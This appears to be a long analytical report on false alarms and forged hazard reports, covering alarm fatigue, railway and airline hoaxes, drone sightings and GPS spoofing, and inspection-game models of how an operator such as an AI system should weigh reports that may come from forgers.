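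Yet Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no sign of the effect. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect.

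The controllers had an advantage over the nurses because they were already watching the aircraft. They often acted before the alert sounded, and a true alert only confirmed what they had seen. A nurse at the other end of a corridor may have no other information about the patient. False alarms probably do less damage when the person hearing them has an independent view of the hazard, such as a camera on the bridge.

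Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because it failed to merge two signals from the same plane. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed the alerts. Diack and colleagues attribute the suppression to how often the alerts occurred, but 315 in 11 months is only about one a day. It may have mattered more that nearly all of them were false. No accident or near miss followed, perhaps because the controllers had other tools that worked.

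### The dispute over tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, the paper estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal.

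This is among the most direct evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. But casualty records don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it, so later researchers asked people what they had done.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents soon after severe weather. A county's false-alarm ratio helped predict whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd, because if people ignore warnings after noticing too many false ones, people in counties with higher ratios should also think false alarms are more common. Perhaps people respond to their experience of false alarms without being able to easily estimate how common they are, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way.

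*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, the average ratio in these counties was about 88%, and some 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Because nearly everyone was exposed to many false alarms, the surveys were unlikely to detect the effect of a much lower ratio.

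These studies leave the cry-wolf effect plausible but unproven. Trainor and colleagues report that most of the wider research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards found no such effect. One reason may be that most people can respond to a tornado warning just by going to a safer room for a while.

Forecasters have nevertheless acted on the worry. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without becoming more skilful, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that such a trade has little effect on the number of deaths, because false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm.

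If the cry-wolf effect is real, it raises the cost of a needless halt. Suppose each needless halt at the imaginary bridge made staff 0.1 percentage points more likely to disregard the next real hazard. The expected loss would be 0.1% of £9.99 million, or about £10,000, which is as much as the delays cost. This would double C, the cost of a needless halt, and roughly double p*, to about 0.002. An effect far too small for any of these surveys to detect could therefore change whether halting on every report is worthwhile.

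### Deaths in which alarms played a part

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries in its database, according to *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013). The alert also cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration database.

Many of these deaths may have had causes other than alarm fatigue. ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, lists the main contributing factors in the Joint Commission's 98 cases, which hospitals reported between January 2009 and June 2012. These factors include missing or inadequate alarm systems, poor settings, alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere, and alarms that somebody had wrongly turned off. Tired or exasperated staff may well turn alarms off, but missing an alarm that nobody could hear isn't evidence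 of fatigue. The count is also incomplete, because hospitals under-report such events.

Drew and colleagues describe a death, publicised in 2010, of a patient at a well-known hospital. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient died, but none of the staff recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Delayed responses endangered none of the 100 children in Bonafide and colleagues' 2017 study, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), but 100 patients are far too few to detect a rare disaster. There is good evidence that nurses answer many alarms slowly and that some patients have died after staff missed one, but these figures are not enough to estimate how many deaths false alarms cause.

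### Cutting alarms without missing emergencies

Boston Medical Center made one of the largest reductions in alarms, on a 24-bed cardiac ward, by removing many lower-level alarms that needed no immediate response. The weekly total fell from 88,000 to 10,000 (Fox News, 2015), or from about 520 alarms per bed per day to 60. Whalen and colleagues reported no adverse events from missed cardiac problems in their 2014 description of the trial. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's director of clinical engineering said that staff "were keenly listening for alarms" afterwards.

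The new settings clearly reduced noise, while the evidence that they are safe is encouraging but weaker. Even the intensive care patients studied by Drew and colleagues had only 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month across 77 beds, equivalent to about five on a 24-bed unit. A short trial on one ward could easily have no missed emergencies even if the new settings had made them somewhat more likely.

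Other hospitals may not get the same benefit from new settings. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes a pilot in an intensive care unit where new defaults and standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Most of the 24 nurses who completed both surveys named problems that new defaults wouldn't solve, such as difficulty working out which device was sounding.

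A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed the alarm for every real emergency by 30 seconds. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds in very premature babies with death and disability, and a 30-second delay would use up half of that minute before a nurse heard the alarm.

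Fixing the cause of a false alarm avoids this trade-off. One San Francisco patient set off 5,725 of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. The patient's signal was weak in six leads but good in a seventh, which the monitor could have used. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor setting that recognises a pacemaker's signals turned on. In West Africa, merging the two position signals correctly would have prevented about 82% of the false conflict alerts.

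Hospitals can also make alarms quicker to check. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018) tested a smartwatch that let nurses assess alarms wherever they were. On a simulated ward, their median response to actionable alarms fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. They also answered unimportant alarms faster, in 1.6 minutes instead of 3.6, probably because glancing at the wrist took so little effort.

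## What has happened when stop signals and hazard reports were faked?

The hospital monitors went off by accident, but railways and airlines also receive faked warnings. Some operators kept stopping for every warning, some began to demand more evidence, and others tried to secure the channel or find a faster way to check. The cases below also include honest mistakes and faults, because operators often can't tell these from forgeries until much later, if at all.

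### Radio-stop signals in Poland

Railway staff in Poland can stop trains in an emergency by sending a radio-stop signal, which triggers the emergency brake on trains that receive it. Nobody weighs the evidence of a hazard first, so almost no evidence is needed to stop a train. The older analogue channel also has no authentication, so the equipment on the train can't check whether railway staff sent the signal.

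On the night of 25–26 August 2023, somebody sent unauthorised stop signals to trains in north-west Poland. The signals delayed more than 20 services, according to Notes from Poland (2023), and railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. SecurityWeek reports that traffic near Szczecin took a few hours to resume.

Police arrested two men in Białystok, at the other end of the country, on 27 August and accused them of sending the signal three times that morning. One was a serving police officer, and both faced up to eight years in prison. TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023) mentions another incident after the two men were in custody, and fake signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on 29 August, according to Reuters (2023).

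A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, and the security website Niebezpiecznik thought a prank was more likely, but the trains would have braked in either case.

PKP PLK, which runs the network, kept the stop rule but shortened the halts. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, told Radio Kraków that because of the growing number of fake signals, dispatchers and drivers now contacted each other immediately to check whether the alarm came from their area. If it didn't, he said, the trains moved off within a few minutes.

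This greatly affects the cost of a needless halt. Delays after British bridge strikes cost about £64 a minute, so at that rate a five-minute stop for one train would cost about £320. If a missed hazard would cost £10 million, stopping would be worthwhile even if only one signal in 31,000 were genuine. The weak point is the restart, because if a track worker sends a real alarm and then drops the radio, a hurried dispatcher might think the alarm was a hoax.

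PKP PLK said in 2023 that the fake signals put no passengers in danger. The security service ABW considered a later case in Wrocław more dangerous. A man had been stopping trains on the city's bridges since March 2024, and ABW (2025) says he risked causing a large-scale transport disaster. That wording may partly reflect the criminal charge, but a train stopped on a bridge is harder to evacuate than one at a platform. After a joint effort by several agencies, officers caught the man, who was 57, in the act on 3 April 2025, and a court ordered his detention for three months.

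Replacing the channel has taken even longer. In 2023 PKP PLK decided to speed up the replacement of analogue radios, and train companies would pay most of the total cost of about 200 million zloty (Radio Kraków). In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets and would study a version of the signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). But PKP PLK could not switch off the analogue system completely until a digital radio network called GSM-R was running, and nobody could give a date because of a dispute with the contractor.

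The first GSM-R lines opened on 14 December 2025, around Warsaw and on the Baltic coast. With the sections added in early 2026, the system covers about 1,500 km, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of what the ministry plans. The company expects the new system to greatly reduce the risk of unauthorised alarms but does not claim it will end them.

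Poor planning may have contributed to the delay. In *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil describes an audit covering 2020 to 2023, when unauthorised signals had already caused disruption. The auditors found that the responsible minister had listed road transport risks in the national crisis plan but no railway risks. They rated the railway companies' own procedures more highly.

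Poland also had good reason to keep obeying stop signals. In November 2025 saboteurs damaged the Warsaw-Lublin railway line with explosives. A train driver reported the damage, and nobody was hurt. There is no sign that the earlier fake signals slowed the response to the driver's report.

### Bomb hoaxes against Indian airlines

Acting on a bomb threat to an airliner means landing early, turning back or searching the aircraft on the ground. Since 2014, India's rules have left the decision on whether to act to a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee, which meets at an airport when a threat arrives. Its members come from the aviation security regulator, the police, the airport and the airline. They classify the threat as "specific", and therefore serious, or "non-specific", which in practice means it is probably a hoax.

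In October 2024, hoax threats against flights began arriving in large numbers, mostly from anonymous accounts on X. By 17 October they had disrupted at least 20 flights, causing emergency landings, evacuations and diversions, according to Crisis24's *India* (2024). One flight from Mumbai to New York was diverted to Delhi. By the end of the month, hoaxers had threatened more than 510 flights in two weeks (Rediff, 2024).

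The regulator changed the assessment rules on 19 October, while the wave of hoax threats was still growing. Outlook India's *Aviation Industry Issues New Guidelines To Check Hoax Bomb Threats To Flights* calls the new approach "multi-layered". *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up* (Kumar, 2024) explains that committees now had to establish who was making the threat, whether the sender belonged to a terrorist or banned organisation, and what the motive was. Committees could also meet by video link, and the government told the Parliament of India that this had made them faster.

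Two days after the change, committees at seven airports considered threats to 30 flights in one night and declared them all "hoax or non-specific". According to The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines* (2024), they did so partly because one X account had posted the messages. This was sensible, because somebody who had put a bomb on one aircraft would have little reason to name many others, and 30 messages from one account are closer to one report than to 30 separate ones.

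The change improved sensitivity, because the committees now looked for evidence about the sender that they might previously have skipped. It also raised the criterion for acting, so a vague message from an unknown account was less likely to force a flight to land. Only the higher criterion necessarily makes a missed bomb more likely.

India's airlines and airports received 999 bomb threats between January and 14 November 2024, and the deputy aviation minister told parliament that every one was false (Aviación al Día (2024)). Even after 999 false threats in a row, the true share of real ones could be as high as about 0.3%, or 1 in 333, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Suppose that diverting and searching an airliner costs £200,000 and losing a full one costs £500 million. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that a threat is real exceeds 1 in 2,500, and the record can't rule out a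 chance that high. The committees therefore couldn't have justified ignoring the next threat on this record alone. They needed the details of the message, or outside knowledge about how real bombers behave.

By late November 2024, the police had opened more than 250 cases over hoax bomb threats but had made only 12 arrests, according to News On AIR's *Around 1,000 hoax bomb threats received in 2024* (2024). The government then set fines of 100,000 rupees for individuals, rising to 10 million for large organisations, and allowed the regulator to ban hoaxers from flying (BOOM's *Government Introduces Strict Penalties for Hoax Bomb Threats to Flights*). Earlier flight bans had covered only people who misbehaved on board.

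A narrower count covers only threats that airlines themselves received. There were 13 in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 728 in 2024, but only 24 in 2025 up to 25 March, according to a government answer that WebJosh (2025) reproduced. At that pace, 2025 would have ended with about 100, still more than in 2023. The new fines may have deterred people, hoaxers may have lost interest once their messages stopped diverting aircraft, or the craze may simply have passed. The annual totals are not enough to separate these explanations.

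India also ordered extra checks at the aircraft steps for all flights. These checks might find a bomb that nobody had announced, and they don't depend on a committee judging a message correctly.

### Drone sightings at airports

On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, reported seeing two drones. The airport closed the runway and, apart from a short reopening overnight, kept it closed until the morning of 21 December. The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers.

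The Gatwick closure lasted so long because new drone sightings kept arriving. The airport would not reopen while there might be a drone nearby, so each report restarted the wait. Sussex Police eventually counted 129 separate sightings and judged that 109 came from credible witnesses, including pilots and airport staff. Yet nobody produced a photograph or video that the police could authenticate. The police wrongly arrested a local couple, and closed the investigation in September 2019 without identifying a culprit.

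No one has confirmed any of the drones with physical evidence. This doesn't prove there were none, and the police continued to believe there had been some. But 109 credible witnesses are weaker evidence than they sound, because once the news was out, thousands of people were searching a dark winter sky for lights. The chief constable also acknowledged that the police's own drones might have accounted for some of the later reports.

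If there was a drone, its pilot risked up to five years in prison for endangering an aircraft. An honest witness who mistook a light for a drone rightly faced no punishment, so penalties would not have reduced such reports.

Better detection helped Gatwick reopen sooner. When someone reported another drone on the evening of 21 December, the airport closed again, but only for about an hour. The army had by then installed equipment to monitor the airspace, and the airport cited it as the reason for reopening. Gatwick later bought its own detection system. The rule about stopping hardly changed, but the airport no longer had to wait for public sightings to stop before it reopened.

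A larger wave of sightings followed in autumn 2025. Copenhagen Airport closed for nearly four hours on 22 September, and Oslo closed for about three the same night. Airports in Germany and Belgium had similar closures over the next few weeks. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch examined about 60 incidents in 11 European countries. They found that in roughly 40 of them, either there was no evidence of a drone or the object was something else, such as a star or an ordinary aircraft. They found firm evidence of a drone in only a few.

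Airports still had reasons to take the reports seriously. About 20 Russian drones had flown into Poland on the night of 9–10 September, so real incursions had become more common. In October, Lithuania repeatedly closed Vilnius Airport because of balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes. But news of real incursions also makes people more likely to mistake a star for a drone, so true and false reports can increase together.

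Several governments responded by buying detectors and giving the police or armed forces more power to bring drones down. Detectors let an airport reopen sooner. When a report is doubtful, shooting is a worse response than closing a runway, because the object may be a helicopter with people in it.

### False terrain warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system that compares their position with a map of the ground and warns the pilots to pull up if they are about to hit it. It has prevented many crashes. Interference with satellite navigation, which became common around several war zones from 2023, can make the aircraft's calculated position wrong by a large distance. The system may then warn pilots to pull up while they are cruising miles above the ground. Most of the interference seems to be aimed at drones and missiles, so these false warnings are probably an unintended side effect.

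OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated in 2024 that false satellite signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 at the start of the year. Nearly 2,000 crew members answered its survey. In its report, the group considered the loss of trust in terrain warnings one of the most serious dangers, because crews were getting used to ignoring them. The effects can outlast the interference, so an aircraft may produce a false warning hours later, near its destination.

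The standard rule is to pull up at once, at least in darkness or cloud. Some crews now switch off the part of the system that depends on satellite positions while they cross affected regions. A more basic part, which measures height above the ground by radio, still works but gives less notice of a mountain ahead.

At cruising altitude, pilots can reasonably ignore the warning because a separate altimeter shows that they are far above any mountain, so the probability of a real hazard is almost zero. On a night approach among hills, pilots should obey the same warning immediately, even if nearly all recent ones were false. If a needless climb and second approach cost £5,000 and a crash would cost £500 million, climbing is worthwhile even for a 1 in 100,000 chance that the hazard is real. The danger is that pilots who get used to ignoring the warning at cruising altitude will also ignore it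 on approach.

The survey measured attitudes and doesn't show how often crews have disregarded a genuine warning. By the time of its report, no crash had been traced to that habit. A 2012 crash in Indonesia shows what can happen when a crew wrongly assumes a terrain warning is false. A Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight was approaching Mount Salak in cloud when the system told the pilots to pull up. The captain thought the map database was at fault and switched the warnings off. All 45 people on board died. Investigators calculated that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning. Satellite interference played no part in the crash, but a pilot who has heard dozens of false warnings has more reason to assume the next one is false too.

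### The Shanghai metro video

At about 6:58 a.m. on 12 June 2026, a 15 cm by 15 cm patch of coating fell from the ceiling above a platform at Jiangpu Road station in Shanghai. Staff swept it up and put out a warning sign. Nobody was hurt and trains ran normally, according to the metro's statement in 海口网's *上海地铁站内顶部大面积坠落？* (2026).

The next day, a 50-year-old woman in another part of China read about the incident and used AI to make a video of a large section of the ceiling falling on passengers. She posted it to attract online traffic, the transit police said in a notice carried by 千龙网's *AI生成“上海地铁站内顶部大面积坠落”虚假视频并发布* (2026). By 15 June the police had placed her in administrative detention, a short period in custody that Chinese police can impose without trial.

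The metro did not stop trains in response to the video. Its staff had dealt with the real damage a day before the fake appeared, so they could compare the video with a ceiling they had seen themselves. The staff at Lancaster had to send somebody to look at the bridge.

The fake video was harder to dismiss because some plaster really had fallen. Anyone who checked would have found that something fell at that station on 12 June, and might have taken this as support for the whole video. An operator that learns a video is AI-made may make the opposite mistake and ignore the part that is true, even though a small piece of falling plaster can be an early sign of a larger problem. Shanghai's metro avoided this mistake by admitting the small fall and repairing the ceiling while denying the collapse. An AI operator should likewise check separately whether the ceiling is sound, even after it has settled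 whether the video is fake.

### The false evacuation of German stations

On the afternoon of 16 October 2026, loudspeakers at Frankfurt's main station and other railway stations in the German states of Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland broadcast instructions to evacuate. It was a false alarm, and an all-clear followed.

The available accounts point to a mistake or a fault, not an attack. The federal police said that somebody at Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, had pressed a button by mistake, and expressly ruled out a technical defect. A Deutsche Bahn spokesman said that a technical defect had caused the automated system to play the wrong announcement. Knauth's *Bahn* (2026) gives both versions, and n-tv's *Fehlalarm an Bahnhöfen in drei Bundesländern fordert zur Evakuierung auf* (2026) also notes the contradiction. Both versions place the cause inside Deutsche Bahn, and neither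 organisation mentioned an outsider. The company apologised for a "regrettable error".

Authentication would not have prevented this, because the announcement came from the railway's own system. Authentication can confirm who sent a message, but an authorised sender can still send the wrong one by mistake. An AI operator that halted without question for any authenticated message would have no protection against such errors.

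Equipment faults can also cause more disruption than fake signals. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, electronic traffic control failed across much of Poland's rail network. Zubrzycka-Wasil reports that the railway withdrew 457 trains and that 1,328 ran late, compared with 25 trains stopped by fake signals on 29 August 2023. The auditors attribute the breakdown to a failure of the control systems, though many people must have suspected sabotage at the time.

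### How the operators' responses compare

| Case | Cost or risk to the sender | Immediate response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish radio-stop signals | Up to eight years in prison, but one man continued for over a year | Trains brake automatically | Same stop rule, faster restarts, gradual move to secure radio |
| Indian bomb hoaxes | Few arrests at first; fines and flight bans later | Diversions, landings and searches | More evidence needed to call a threat serious |
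| Gatwick drone sightings | Prison for a drone pilot, nothing for a mistaken witness | Runway closed after each sighting | Detection equipment, faster reopening |
| False terrain warnings | Little or none for those causing the interference | Pull up | Some crews disregard or switch off warnings in affected areas |
| Shanghai metro video | Administrative detention | Trains kept running | None announced |
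| German station announcements | No forger known | Evacuation message, then an all-clear | None announced |

The disruption a halt would cause largely explains these choices. A Polish train could restart in minutes, so ignoring stop signals would have gained little. Indian airlines faced hundreds of threats, each of which could divert a full aircraft, and under the old standard a few anonymous accounts could have grounded much of the fleet. Gatwick couldn't safely raise its threshold for closing, because a drone can bring down an airliner, but it also couldn't stay shut indefinitely, so it paid for a way to check reports.

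Only an operator that owned the channel could secure it. PKP PLK can replace its radios, though slowly and at great expense. An Indian airline cannot control who opens an account on X, and no airport can authenticate lights in the sky. Most of the reports that an AI operator receives from the public will also come through channels it does not control.

No operator in the six cases is known to have missed a real hazard because earlier reports had been false. This is only mildly reassuring, because real hazards of these kinds are so rare that even a careless policy could appear to work for years. Terrain warnings are the most concerning, because pilots have seconds to decide, they hear the same words whether the warning is true or false, and many of them have now experienced false warnings themselves.

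## What is the best rule when the reporter may be an adversary?

Halting for every report about the imaginary bridge gained £5.0 million a year when all 500 annual reports were honest and one of them was true. We now add some forgers and assume, for now, that a forged report looks exactly like an honest one.

Each forgery costs its sender an amount k, which covers time, equipment and the expected punishment. Each halt it causes is worth g to the sender. If the operator halts for a share s of all reports, a forgery earns its sender s × g on average, so forging pays when

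s × g > k

Let k be £50 and g be £10,000, where g equals what the delays cost the railway. That value of g would suit somebody who wants the disruption for its own sake. A bored teenager might value a stopped train at much less, and an extortionist at more.

### Where the forgeries stop

If the operator halts for every report, £50 buys £10,000 worth of disruption and forgeries multiply. They dilute the one true report until halting is no longer worthwhile. With F forgeries a year, the share of true reports is 1 / (500 + F), and this falls to the halt threshold, p* = 1/1,000, when

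F = 1,000 − 500 = 500

If there are more forgeries than that, halting loses money on average, so the operator should ignore the reports. But if it ignores them all, forgers gain nothing and give up. The share of true reports then climbs back to 1 in 500 and the operator should start halting again, so neither always halting nor never halting is a stable policy.

In a game-theoretic equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Here, the equilibrium has 500 forgeries a year and an operator that halts for a share s = k/g of reports, or 0.5%. Because exactly one report in 1,000 is true, the operator neither gains nor loses by halting, so it has no reason to halt more or less often. A forgery earns £50 on average and costs £50, so forgers have no reason to send more or fewer.

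The railway operator receives 1,000 reports a year, halts for five of them, and acts on a real hazard about once in 200 years. Its expected gain has fallen from £5.0 million to zero, so it would do just as well without a reporting line. The forgers don't profit either, since they spend £25,000 a year on disruption that they value at £25,000.

### Ticket inspectors

The same mathematics appears in inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody is obeying a rule. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) works through ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who dodges the fare risks a fine. The passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the company should check 5% of passengers. If each check costs €1.50, the equilibrium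 share of fare dodgers is that cost divided by the fine, or 2.5%.

In these games each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. How often the company checks depends on what dodging is worth to the passenger, and how often passengers dodge depends on what a check is worth to the company. On the bridge, the number of forgeries depends on the operator's costs, and the share of reports the operator acts on depends on the forger's costs.

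Harsher punishment may therefore not reduce forgery. Suppose the police make forging a hundred times as costly, so that k rises from £50 to £5,000. The new equilibrium still has 500 forgeries a year, because the operator now halts for half of all reports, which makes forging exactly as tempting as before. The operator still gains nothing. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, cites a 1990 article by George Tsebelis titled "Penalty has no impact on crime". (In Munich a higher fine does reduce dodging, but only because the company keeps the money and so has more reason to check.) On the bridge, a penalty stops forgery outright once k exceeds g. Below that level, it helps only if something else also changes, such as the operator's ability to stick to a rule.

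Avenhaus also reports that Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that the extra fares inspectors collected covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In equilibrium the two amounts should be equal. One reason for the shortfall was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. An operator that halts for 0.5% of reports on average has the same weakness if forgers can predict which reports will cause a halt.

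### What commitment adds

So far the operator has chosen its best response to whatever the forgers do. Suppose instead that it fixes s in advance, slightly below k/g, and forgers know it won't change s. Forging now loses money, so nobody forges. The operator halts for about 0.5% of the 500 honest reports and gains 0.5% of £5.0 million, or £25,000 a year.

That is better than nothing, but it recovers only one two-hundredth of what the forgers took away. The amount depends on how costly forging is:

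| Cost of a forgery, k | Share of reports acted on | Gain a year without commitment | Gain a year with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.01% | £0 | £500 |
| £50 | 0.5% | £0 | £25,000 |
| £1,000 | 10% | £0 | £500,000 |
| £5,000 | 50% | £0 | £2.5 million |
| Over £10,000 | 100% | £5.0 million | £5.0 million |

Commitment helps much more in arms control. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspector checks whether a state is keeping to a treaty, using tests that sometimes raise false alarms. The state will cheat some of the time if the inspector merely chooses whether to run the tests, but it keeps to the treaty if the inspector always runs them and credibly announces a high enough false-alarm rate. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this inspector a leader because the state has to respond to a strategy that is already fixed.

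The arms inspector deters cheating by using a more sensitive test, which causes some extra false alarms. Commitment helps the bridge operator very little, because the operator deters forgery by responding to fewer reports and so misses nearly every true warning.

Keeping the commitment would also be hard. Once it has deterred the hoaxers, every report is honest and halting for one would gain £10,000 on average, but the operator still has to ignore 199 out of 200. Software could do that more reliably than a signaller, but its owners could see what they were giving up and might well change the setting. A good reputation may work as well as a formal promise. Andreozzi found that a forward-looking inspector who faces a changing population of short-sighted offenders does as well as one who can commit. A bridge operator will outlast most hoaxers, so it might earn its £25,000 through reputation.

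The alternative is to stay flexible and respond to the number of reports that arrive. Leshem and Tabbach compare these two approaches in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, where an enforcer can either move first or let the offender do so. On the bridge, flexibility works badly against a well-organised forger, who can send just 499 forgeries a year. Slightly more than one report in 1,000 is then still true, so the operator halts for all of them. The forger causes nearly £5.0 million of disruption, and the operator is left with a gain of £10,000.

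There is some evidence that real groups think this way. In *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, Brown (2015) studied militant groups that telephoned warnings before their bombs went off, and argues that they ration their hoaxes so that the government keeps responding. In Brown's game, a government has to decide whether to believe a warning, and should respond when the probability of a real bomb exceeds the cost of responding divided by the harm avoided. This is the formula for p*, except that Brown adds the political penalty for ignoring a true warning to the harm, which lowers the threshold.

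### When lying costs nothing

As k approaches zero, the share of reports that the operator can justify acting on also approaches zero, and the channel becomes worthless with or without commitment. Software that generates messages and pictures lowers k toward zero, leaving little in k besides the expected punishment.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and nobody can verify it. In the founding model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender never reveals the exact facts and in effect reports only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in. A contractor who slightly prefers caution might credibly convey "minor damage" or "serious damage", but not the exact width of a crack.

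How much a message can tell the receiver depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests agree. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium leaves them no better off than "babbling", in which the message has no connection to the facts. A track worker and the operator both want the trains to stop only if the bridge is broken, so the operator can learn from the worker's report without verifying it. The problem is that forgers use the same channel, and the operator can't tell them apart from the track worker.

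In some models, people can keep quiet but can't lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these models and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum based on the cost of lying. The ratio k/g places the bridge on a similar scale, and at 0.5% it is very close to the cheap-talk end.

### The forger who wants to be disbelieved

A saboteur who plans to damage the bridge has no use for needless halts and wants the operator to ignore the real warning when it comes. Three possible rules give very different results against the two kinds of forger:

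| Operator's rule | Forger who wants halts | Forger who wants a real warning ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for every report | Gets £10,000 of disruption for each £50 | Gets nothing, however many reports they send |
| Halt for just under 0.5% of reports | Loses money on every forgery | Has a 99.5% chance of success without sending anything |
| Halt while at least 1 in 1,000 reports is true | Can cause up to 500 halts a year | Can end all halts by sending slightly more than 500 forgeries, for about £25,000 |

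The rule that best resists one forger is ideal for the other. Both forgers can exploit the third rule, although it looks like a sensible compromise and an operator that recalculated its base rate every year would end up following it.

The £25,000 is also an overestimate for most bridges. On a bridge with the same base rate but only ten reports a year, a saboteur would need only ten forgeries, which would cost £500. Honest false alarms can also reduce the number of forgeries needed. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts modelled banks that face fines if they fail to report money laundering. When the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and investigators learn less from the reports as a whole. If a railway disciplined staff so harshly for missing damage that honest reports rose from 500 a year to 900, with still only one of them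 true, a saboteur would need about 100 forgeries instead of 500.

An attacker may be able to discredit warnings without forging anything, by delaying the attack. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, found that an attacker's ability to do this can benefit both the expert giving the warnings and the person receiving them. The expert has to worry more about false alarms and so has less reason to exaggerate, which makes the warnings more believable. Bakshi and Pinker's *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* is less encouraging. In their model, a terrorist may hold back because of a public warning, which people then mistake for a false alarm. This leads either to very long periods of warning or to more attacks while the warning level is low. A railway operator that stopped trains because of a saboteur would face a similar choice between a very long halt and a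 greater risk of attack once trains resumed.

Raising or lowering the halt threshold therefore can't solve the problem, because it only changes which forger benefits. A good solution has to make forging harder or riskier, make halts less harmful, or give the operator evidence that forgers can't easily fake.

Cheaper halts can help a great deal. If staff could check the bridge by camera within five minutes, a needless halt would cost about £320, like the short Polish stops, and halting for every report would be a mistake only if there were more than 30,000 forgeries a year. If the shorter stop were also worth only £320 to the forger, an operator that committed to a rule could act on about 16% of reports without attracting any forgeries, which would raise its gain from £25,000 a year to about £1.5 million.

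### Forgers with limited budgets

Real forgers run out of time, money or interest, whereas the equilibrium assumes that somebody will always send another forgery if they gain from it. If forgers can send only 200 reports a year in total, the operator should halt for every report, and it still gains £3.0 million. Each forgery it halts for costs it £10,000, and always halting remains better than the committed 0.5% rule until forgers can send about 498 reports a year.

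So it matters a lot whether anyone is likely to send 500 forged reports about one bridge. A prankster using the phone would have to make more than one call a day for a year, which few would keep up, but somebody with a script and a supply of fake accounts could send them all in an afternoon. India's wave of about 1,000 hoax bomb threats in 2024 was larger, but it covered a whole country.

Penalties also become useful again when forgers have limited budgets. A forger with £25,000 can send 500 reports if each costs £50, but only 50 if each costs £500. Against 50 forgeries, halting on every report gains £4.5 million. Penalties fail to reduce forgery only when there are always more forgers waiting.

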